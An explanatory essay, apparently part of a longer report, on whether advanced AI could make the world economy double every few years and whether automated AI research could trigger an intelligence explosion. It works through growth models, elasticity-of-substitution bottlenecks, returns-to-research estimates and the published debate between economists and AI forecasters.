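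If φ is below 1, technology can't keep growing at a steady rate unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Kremer's estimates, which combine the historical pattern with modern growth rates, suggest that technology eventually grows twice as fast as population. If population grows at 1% a year, technology then doubles every 35 years. If population grows at 0.5%, technology doubles every 70 years, and if population is constant, each doubling takes longer than the last.

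AI might restart the loop, which broke when families grew richer and chose to have fewer children. If machines could do research and most other work, a richer economy could build more of them. More output would again lead to more workers, who would produce more ideas and more output.

Roodman's analysis of standard growth models supports this reasoning. These models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, usually population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. When every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or dies away instead of settling at a steady positive rate. AI would make labour depend on output in this way.

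This argument depends less on ancient history than the forecasts of 2047 and 2060 do. If Garfinkel is right that growth before industrialization rose in steps, Kremer's loop loses much of its historical support, but machines that can do human work could still create a similar one. The historical B of 0.55 reflects a loop that depended on human births and took a generation to complete. Even if it is accurate, we can't use it to predict how fast growth would accelerate when new workers are made in factories.

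## Could AI make the world economy double every two or three years?

Most growth models imply that AI could make the world economy double this quickly if machines can do nearly all work and cost little compared with what they produce. We can't check this against history, because no past economy could manufacture its own workers. The main dispute is whether a few jobs that only people can do would hold back the rest of the economy.

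### Where the 30% threshold comes from

The usual threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, comes from Davidson's (2021) full report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson chose 30% because it is ten times the present rate, and no theory implies that exact number. At 25% a year, output would still double every 3.1 years.

In Davidson's rough figures, annual growth took 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and more than 150 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson concludes that someone who doesn't know why growth rose shouldn't rule out another rise, but doesn't claim that 30% comes next. Roodman's hyperbolic model gives 2043 as the median first year of explosive growth, but it overstates how fast the economy is growing now. When Davidson adjusted the forecast to start from actual growth of about 3.5%, the predicted date moved back about 40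 years, to the 2080s. Both forecasts assume that more output will again lead to more workers, which would now require AI.

Davidson gives explosive growth a probability of at least 10% this century. This combines a more than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. Davidson's central estimate, described as unstable, is about 30% in the report and 25% in the summary. Davidson also gives a probability of at least 25%, with a central estimate of 40%, that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years, growing 1.4% a year. In that scenario, population growth slows, the number of researchers stops rising quickly, and new ideas keep getting harder to find. The summary's central estimates leave 35% for outcomes between these two.

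Davidson later became more confident that human-level AI would arrive. One of his earlier reports put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at about 20%, but Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives his view as a 50% chance by 2040. If human-level AI would still have a one-in-three chance of producing explosive growth, the possibility of its arrival by 2040 would alone contribute about 17 percentage points to the overall chance of explosive growth. His 2026 paper, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), sets out demanding conditions under which automating AI research would produce explosive growth.

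### What changes when output can buy workers

Investment today can add more machines but not more adults to work with them. Davidson imagines handing out laptops a billion at a time. The first billion would raise output, but after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because nobody would be free to use them. An AI system that could do any job done on a laptop would remove that limit.

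Let s be the share of output that people save and invest, A the output from each unit of capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

growth of capital = s × A − δ

This is an accounting identity, so it holds in any economy. Full automation changes what happens to A, output per unit of capital, as capital builds up. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses values close to those of the present US economy: saving of 20%, depreciation of 5% and output per unit of capital of 0.4. These give growth of 3% a year. If people suddenly saved 40%, capital would at first grow by 11% a year. But with a limited number of workers, each new machine would add less output than the one before. Output per unit of capital would fall until it reached 0.2, and growth would return to 3%. If machines did all the work, the number of workers would no longer limit output,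 and output per unit of capital would stay at 0.4. Capital and output would both keep growing at 11% a year, and output would double every 6.6 years.

The table applies the formula to a fully automated economy in which a tenth of capital wears out each year.

| Output per unit of capital | Growth with 20% saving | Growth with 40% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (near today's level) | −3.3% | 3.3% (doubles in 21 years) |
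| 1/2 | 0% | 10% (7.3 years) |
| 1 | 10% (7.3 years) | 30% (2.6 years) |
| 2 | 30% (2.6 years) | 70% (1.3 years) |

Full automation is therefore not enough by itself to make the world economy double every two or three years. If annual output stayed near a third of the capital stock, as it is today, even an economy that saved 40% of its output would grow at about the present rate. Doubling that fast also requires machines that quickly produce output worth as much as they cost to build.

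In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how fast an economy with AI workers could grow. They assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second, and costs $15,000. In their model, an economy that saved 20% of its output would then grow by 30% a year, which implies that it produces 1.5 units of output a year per unit of capital. This ratio is far above today's because firms could use many more workers with each factory or lorry. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, which they also consider possible, people would have to save everything they produced to reach 30% growth.

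Their main estimate looks too optimistic given the prices they used. The $15,000 appears to buy one year of computing, but the model requires the cost of a machine that lasts three years. At $45,000, the required saving rate is 43%. Adding depreciation of 30% a year, which they leave out of the main result, doubles the rate to 86%. But they expect the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and three halvings would lower the required rate to 20%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, without which AI workers couldn't do most physical jobs.

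### Adding better technology

So far A has been constant. Suppose it starts at a third and rises by 1.2% a year, the average growth of total factor productivity in American business since 1950. With 40% saving and 10% depreciation, growth would rise from 3.3% to 30% in 92 years. If A rose by 3% a year, this would take 37 years, and at 10% a year, less than 12. The growth rate would keep rising without limit, though output would never become infinite.

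If the machines also do research, technology improves faster as output grows. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated how quickly ideas get harder to find, and their estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually makes technology only 25% better. But in a fully automated economy, doubling all the machines would double output even if technology stayed the same. The two effects together raise output 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times. Because doubling the inputs more than doubles output, growth keeps accelerating, as it did in Kremer's model of population. Scarce land or energy could weaken the effect, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that acceleration continues as long as doubling the machines alone raises output at least 1.6 times.

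*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which production generates data, and data let firms automate more tasks. Data or capital alone can produce only finite growth, but together they make output infinite at a finite date if A rises as any positive power of output. The size of the power matters a great deal in practice, because tripling A would require output to grow ninefold if the power were 0.5 and 59,000-fold if it were 0.1.

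### What if some work can't be automated?

Suppose half of all costs go on tasks that only people can do, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. Machines then take over the other half at no cost. If all the workers and equipment this frees can move to the remaining tasks, twice as much effort goes into them and output doubles. Output can't double again until people get better at those tasks. The doubling would add 3.5% a year to growth if it took 20 years. If it took 2.6 years, it would count as explosive growth, but that growth would last only those 2.6 years.

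The limit loosens if having more of one thing can partly make up for having less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when proportions are fixed, and at 1 or above no task is essential. If h is the share of costs that stays manual and the rest becomes free, output rises by a factor of

(1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ)) if the freed workers and equipment stay where they are, or

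(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)) if they all move to the manual tasks.

| σ | Half of costs manual, nothing moves | Half manual, everything moves | A tenth manual, nothing moves | A tenth manual, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

These are one-off gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. For growth to average 30% a year, a 27-fold gain has to happen within about 12 years and a hundredfold gain within 18.

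Much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists comes from assuming different cells of this table. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and don't let inputs move between tasks. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 19% (the paper prints 18%). Letting the freed inputs move to other tasks would raise the gain to 78%. Erdil and Besiroglu let all inputs move and consider values of σ up to 0.87. With a tenth of tasks still manual and σ at 0.5, they get a hundredfold gain.

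The evidence on σ favours the cautious side. Jones and Tonetti cite a review in which the average estimate for capital and labour is 0.3, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. They add that computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power increased enormously. That share should have risen if computing could easily replace other inputs. Charles Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, says a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. That is more than 26 doublings, during which American income per person only a little more than doubled. But those computers needed people to use them, so their record may be a poor guide to machines that can work without people.

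The optimists have the better case that labour and capital can move between industries over a long period, but the pessimists are more persuasive about a short one. Retraining a redundant programmer as a nurse takes a few years, and converting an office block into a hospital also takes time.

### Why the last tasks matter most

If bottlenecks limit growth, most of the gain comes near the end of automation. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, σ is 0.5 and all the effort freed by automation moves to the remaining tasks. Automating the first tenth of tasks adds 2.1% a year to growth for ten years. Going from 80% to 90% automated adds 15% a year, and going from 90% to 99% adds 67% a year. Slow growth in the early decades of automation is therefore poor evidence about growth near the end. The calculation assumes unlimited machine effort on every automated task. If AI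 could supply only nine times as much effort as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold even with everything automated, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the whole process in a draft whose numbers they call preliminary. In one version, machines keep improving as they have across American business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a doubling time of 28 years. For the next 75 years, the results look the same whether AI eventually automates every task or leaves 3% to people forever. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last manual tasks.

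The fast version has 13% growth in 2040, a rate that doubles output every 5.7 years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this version automates tasks too slowly, and predicts growth of at least 30% by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth won't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of essential tasks, including choosing which hypothesis to test.

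*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that checking AI's work could be the last manual task, and argues that if machines did 99% of tasks, the 1% left for human oversight would still prevent a singularity. That 1% would prevent infinite output, but if 1% of costs stay manual and everyone can move into oversight, output still rises at least a hundredfold, even if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes Daron Acemoglu's argument that much of the economy consists of hard tasks such as health care, which is about 18% of American output. If health care were the only work left to people, output could still grow 5.6-fold. These estimates are generous, since few people would make good auditors or surgeons.

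Physical work is a more serious obstacle because there is so much of it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that movements people find easy are often hard for machines. In its model, people keep some work permanently if one essential physical task would take infinite computing power to automate. If computing power is limited, a task that would take a large but finite amount has the same effect. The model shows that such a bottleneck is possible, but not that any real task has these properties.

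### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review Davidson's report. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thought 30% growth very unlikely. He objected to the argument from earlier tenfold jumps because the ratio depends on a starting rate that nobody knows. A rise to 3% growth is tenfold from 0.3%, a hundredfold from 0.03%, and infinite from zero. Whatever the starting rate, growth rose by about three percentage points, and nothing like a 30-point rise has ever happened.

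Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive, so he gives it less weight. But he imagines economists in 1600 wrongly dismissing 3% growth by the same reasoning. He also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes rates arbitrarily close to zero. This answers the objection that the method could justify any forecast, but it doesn't make a third tenfold jump likely.

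Jones also asks what 30% annual growth would mean in practice, since incomes would rise 706-fold in 25 years and American incomes today are only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answers that much of humanity's earlier progress went into feeding more people rather than making each one richer. He adds that some people already consume $1 million a year, while the world average income is about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million would be a hundredfold gain without any new inventions, and would take 18 years at 30% growth.

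Jones replies that poor countries have failed to adopt existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which AI wouldn't obviously fix. Rich people also spend money on other people's time and scarce places to live, and not everyone can have more of those at once. Jones does find a single decade of 30% growth more plausible than growth at that rate for longer.

Their sharpest disagreement is about bottlenecks. Jones calculates that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson calculates that it would quadruple income. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but Davidson uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 2/3, while Jones's answer implies about 0.37. Both results assume that no resources move between tasks. If all resources could move, income would rise eightfold with Davidson's value and threefold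 with Jones's.

Jones adds that machines can automate a task without improving the result much. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a thousand more of them won't get anyone across town faster. Someone would have to invent a better way to travel, and inventions need experiments. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people or robots to build one. Davidson's best answer is that AI could first expand services that need little new equipment, such as medical advice, teaching and step-by-step guidance for less skilled workers. That could produce a burst of growth, but Jones points out that the price of those services and their share of the economy would fall as they became plentiful.

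The two sides disagree less about what would happen if the machines existed. Jones told Understanding AI that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". His doubts are mostly about whether AI will get that far.

### Law, construction, ideas and the human touch

Governments might not allow growth that fast. They could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or keep AI companies from using copyrighted data. Displaced doctors, lawyers and public employees would have reason to demand such rules. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because any country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control, and cite Britain's failed attempt from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and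 machinery from leaving. But the British example shows only that people get around bans. Regulation could still prevent explosive growth by slowing it, since a hundredfold increase in output spread over 50 years averages only 9.6% growth a year.

Building things takes time, too. China sustained growth of around 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite single-year rates of about 15%, so explosive growth would need twice the pace of the best years on record. They calculate that investment delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly, but the effect is larger in the simple formula. The economy with 40% saving, output of 1 per unit of capital and 10% depreciation grows at 30% a year. If every machine took two years to build, growth would fall to about 18.5%, a doubling every four years, because people would have paid for each year's new machines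 two years earlier, when the economy was 29% smaller. AI might speed up construction, but the argument would then depend on how much faster it became.

The objection that ideas are getting harder to find is weaker, since the models above already include this effect and still show accelerating growth. It matters more if AI automates research while people still make the goods. Philippe Aghion and colleagues describe such an economy, and with Bloom's estimate its growth slows down even though machines do all the research. Davidson's preferred reply is that machines able to do any research could also work out how to automate production. That is reasonable for factory work, but it doesn't address cases where the obstacle is a law or a customer's preference.

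Customers may prefer people to machines for some services. Many people pay a barista even though coffee machines make excellent coffee, and few parents would leave a toddler with a robot. As everything else got cheaper, such services would make up a growing share of the economy and increasingly determine its growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of tasks. With σ at 0.7, output could still grow at least 2,000-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, it would grow between 27-fold and 72-fold, enough for a decade of explosive growth if the gain came quickly. GWP might also miss much of the change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes GDP from physical expansion in factories, buildings and infrastructure, which could be very fast even while human services held back measured output.

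Unreliable AI would be a similar bottleneck, because people would have to supervise it or make the important decisions themselves. If a quarter of tasks stayed manual for this reason and σ were a third, output could rise eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu say an eightfold gain in under a decade would be explosive, but growth would average 30% a year only if the gain took less than eight years. They concede that this combination of a quarter and a third could plausibly block explosive growth, though they think both numbers are pessimistic.

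### How likely is it overall?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to be decisive. Yet they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about one in two, assuming AI that can do nearly all work. These judgements are compatible. If each of the five "unlikely" objections had a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the four "very unlikely" ones had a 5% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be correlated, since several depend on σ and all depend on how good AI is at solving problems, and this correlation would raise the chance above 36%.

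Their estimate is closer to Davidson's than it looks. They describe his 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but it already includes the chance that such AI never arrives. His conditional figure was more than one in three. Both reports give much higher odds than Benjamin Jones would. All of these numbers are judgements about how many of the obstacles would turn out to be real, not results from a model, and history offers no example of an economy in which machines did most of the work.

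## What happens if each doubling of AI progress is faster than the last?

The hyperbolic models of economic history, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, can also describe AI progress. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to AI in 1985, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) retells his example. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and computing speed first doubles in two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4), so computing speed becomes infinite at that point.

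Solomonoff's example leaves out some obstacles. Ord notes that each doubling of chip speed has needed more researchers and more money than the last, and that a new generation of chips takes time to produce. Recent work concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, while new chips may need factories that take years to build.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

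Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their equation is

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this and dividing by A makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ − β).

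Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 = 1.31, and the next doubling takes 1 / 1.31 = 76% as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about how often better software has been halving the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth 16 days. Growth is ten times as fast as at the start after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Those nine doublings take 17 months in total. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

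The full series of doublings ends after 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19 months, less than two months after the 17-month forecast. In any hyperbola, the time left is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a tenfold speed-up always takes nine-tenths of the time that was left. The 17-month forecast therefore depends on the equation holding for most of the time until a date when it must fail.

Doubling times shrink more slowly in the software series than in Roodman's model of world output, where each doubling took 68% as long as the one before. The software series ends much sooner only because its first doubling takes 4.5 months, while the economy's took 19 years. All the dates scale with the length of that first doubling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of software progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Those rates imply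 first doublings of 7.6 and 3.6 months, which would put the tenfold speed-up at 29 and 14 months respectively.

The λ value of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they would surely duplicate some of one another's work. Ord says the standard model limits λ to 1. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months.

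A high λ is a much bigger problem if the workforce grows suddenly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. If a company switched from 2,000 human researchers to an AI workforce of that size, then by the equation, progress would be about 400,000 times faster (10,000^1.4), and software quality would double in 30 seconds. Even with λ at 1, it would double in 20 minutes. The 17-month calculation avoids this problem by starting at roughly today's pace.

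Results like these come from assuming that research can be divided into any number of parallel tasks. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible for very large workforces, but still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, observe that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

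### What if r is lower?

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, which equals λ / β. An r of 2 means software quality doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next one, so progress accelerates. The averages above give r = 1.40 / 1.01 = 1.39.

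The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months for nine doublings | Months until progress is ten times faster | Months until the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 154% | 403 | never | never |
| 0.73 | 121% | 97 | never | never |
| 1 | 100% | 40.5 | never | never |
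| 1.07 | 95% | 34 | 85 | 94 |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 3.21 | 21% | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

At r = 1, progress never speeds up, but software still becomes 512 times better in under three and a half years. At r = 0.73, the ninth doubling takes 20 months. Small changes in r near the threshold matter a great deal. Lowering r from 1.39 to 1.07 increases the time to reach the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to seven years.

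Existing data can't determine r that precisely. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with improvements in software efficiency. Their 90% intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09 in computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 in language models. Only the interval for language models excludes a slowdown. The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

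They also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and spending on computing to measure research effort. Staff grew at a continuous annual rate of 0.85, computing at 1.3 and software efficiency at 1.1. If computing has two-thirds of the weight in research effort, r is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96, so changing the measure of research effort can move the estimate below the threshold.

The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run, but most estimates of r use the efficiency of training. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) relies mainly on how quickly the computing needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen. That evidence comes from a few open models over a short period, so Tadepalli also uses three measures of training efficiency. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff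 at 0.86, giving r = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Growth of 0.92 a year doubles efficiency every nine months. If the first doubling takes nine months and r is 1.07, the tenfold speed-up would take 14 years. Companies would build many more chips in that time, so a calculation that assumes fixed computing power would no longer apply.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, because AI can't yet do every research task. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks hold back the rest, as manual work does in models of the whole economy. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. The central estimate for new tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

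Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

The estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers may have credited software with gains that depended on larger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves efficiency greatly in large training runs but much less in small ones. If computing power had stayed fixed, it would have looked like a smaller advance.

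The size of this effect could decide the question. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, as they assume, r would be ln 2.5 / ln 3 = 0.83 using the large-scale figure and 0.37 using the small-scale one.

They also give an extreme case in which AI capability is

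C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is computing power for training. If A is 10 and T is 80, three doublings of A raise capability eightfold. Further doublings achieve nothing until someone builds more computers. Historical data from a period when T was always growing might show no sign of this limit.

Correcting several omissions would raise estimates of r. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training and improvements to the software that lets it use tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of existing ones, though an exceptional researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill point out that AI companies use ideas from universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Counting academic work would therefore lower the measured growth in research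 effort. If effort had only doubled each year while software became three times as efficient, r would be 1.58 instead of 1.

### Do experiments need more computers?

AI researchers use most of their computing power to try out ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs for its products. If a million AI researchers had to share the same computers for their experiments, most might spend their time waiting.

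Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect of this by assuming that computing contributes two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computers then raises effective research by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%. This divides every estimate of r by three. All the central estimates fall below 1, and of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models still extends above 1, to 1.07. In the 17-month calculation, the effective λ would fall from 1.40 to 0.47, and each doubling would take 46% longer than the last.

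That formula still allows unlimited progress from adding researchers, only more slowly. If labour and computing are harder to substitute for each other, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If computing and labour have equal weight, the limit is 2^5 = 32, calculated with the same formula as the limit on gains from partly automating the economy.

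Even a 30-fold speed-up would make software that now doubles every 4.5 months double in under five days. But if computing power stayed fixed and ideas got harder to find at the rate in the 17-month calculation, each later doubling would take twice as long as the last, and progress would return to its present pace after about five doublings.

Evidence on how easily labour can replace computing is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data they collected from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and got opposite results. In the first model, labour can readily replace computing, while in the second, each input is close to useless without the other.

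The main question is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues read the available data as ruling out a software-only explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training by the same proportion, so experiments would lag just as far behind. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but some extrapolations from very small ones already succeed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover, which would provide better evidence than another fit to the same historical data.

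### How strong is the feedback now?

AI already helps with AI research, so it should be possible to measure part of the loop before AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. For progress to accelerate without more people or computers, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of software progress

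They set the first number at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency raises the score by 4.5 points. One extra point therefore has to increase research effort by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

The actual gain was probably below 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is ln 4 / 16 = 8.7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold increase in productivity over the same period.

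This is an average over a period when the benefit of each additional point was probably rising. Early models gave researchers almost no help however much they improved, so the latest point may already help much more than the average one. The calculation suggests that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, but it can't show how far away the threshold is.

### Shrinking doubling times without a singularity

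Even if the feedback is strong enough, improvements don't arrive continuously. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can begin the same work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time and relates it to the doubling time:

D = T / log₂(A_new / A_old)

Here D is the doubling time, T is the generation time and the fraction is the improvement made in that round. A one-month round that doubles software quality and a two-month round that quadruples it both give a doubling time of one month. Doubling times can therefore shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round achieves more. Growth is superexponential in both cases if doubling times keep shrinking towards zero, but only shorter rounds can produce a singularity.

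Suppose every round takes three months, but the first multiplies software quality by 2, the second by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, then 0.75 and 0.375, halving each time as in Solomonoff's example. Software is 32,768 times better after one year, and after two years the multiple has 77 digits, but it never becomes infinite. This is because the doubling time halves with each round instead of with each doubling. Each round contains twice as many doublings as the last, and each doubling takes half as long, so every round still takes three months.

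Suppose each round adds only the starting amount of quality, taking it from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and so on, but the rounds take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into six months, so quality becomes infinite at the end, even though each round brings a smaller percentage gain than the last. Four hours before the end, quality is only 11 times its starting level, so nearly all the growth comes from later rounds that are too short for anyone to carry out.

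Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions: the lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, and quality must eventually pass every fixed level. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the first condition. If they take 1 month, ½ a month, ⅓ of a month and so on, like the doublings in Ronald Lee's model, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each round achieves.

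In the 17-month calculation, the tenth doubling takes only 12 days. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can take three months or more. If each round still required a three-month run, each run would have to make software almost 200 times better to keep up that pace. Companies could improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody knows the limits of either approach.

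Ord expects some minimum generation time. Growth would then accelerate as machines took over the research and shortened the generations, settle at a much faster exponential rate once generations couldn't get any shorter, and slow as software approached its limits. We couldn't tell from an early acceleration whether growth was following this path or a more extreme one. If monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% continued in that pattern, quality would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date even though the start looks like a hyperbola. Even without a singularity, a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

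### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Progress in other sectors could also speed up the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. For example, better AI software might help design chips, and better chips would run more AI researchers.

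Two feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would fade on its own. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while 1% better chips speed up chip progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.3%. Neither sector's effect on itself reaches the 1% it would need to accelerate alone. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.4, and these shortfalls multiply to 0.08. The effects of each sector on the other multiply to 0.09. Because 0.09 is larger, growth accelerates when the two sectors are combined. If each of those effects were 0.25 instead of 0.3, their product would be 0.0625 and growth would eventually slow.

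In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that tasks AI can't yet do wouldn't prevent a singularity if automation advanced fast enough. Ord's objection about the length of each round still applies, and more strongly to chips than to software, since new production equipment can take years to develop.

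Faster progress in AI software could also have little effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI research is mostly digital, and an AI system can often check quickly whether a change has worked, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. If AI improved much faster at writing efficient software than at running a hospital or a building site, software quality could double every few weeks while economic growth hardly changed.

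## Do fast-doubling AI measures predict fast economic growth?

Fast-doubling AI measures do not by themselves predict fast economic growth. The length of task that AI can complete, the computing power that runs it and the revenue of the largest AI companies have all been doubling in less than a year, while the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. An AI sector that kept doubling that fast would come to dominate total growth, but growth would look ordinary until a few years before that happened. A forecast of fast growth therefore depends on whether the sector could keep up that pace once it was a large part of the economy.

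### Current doubling times

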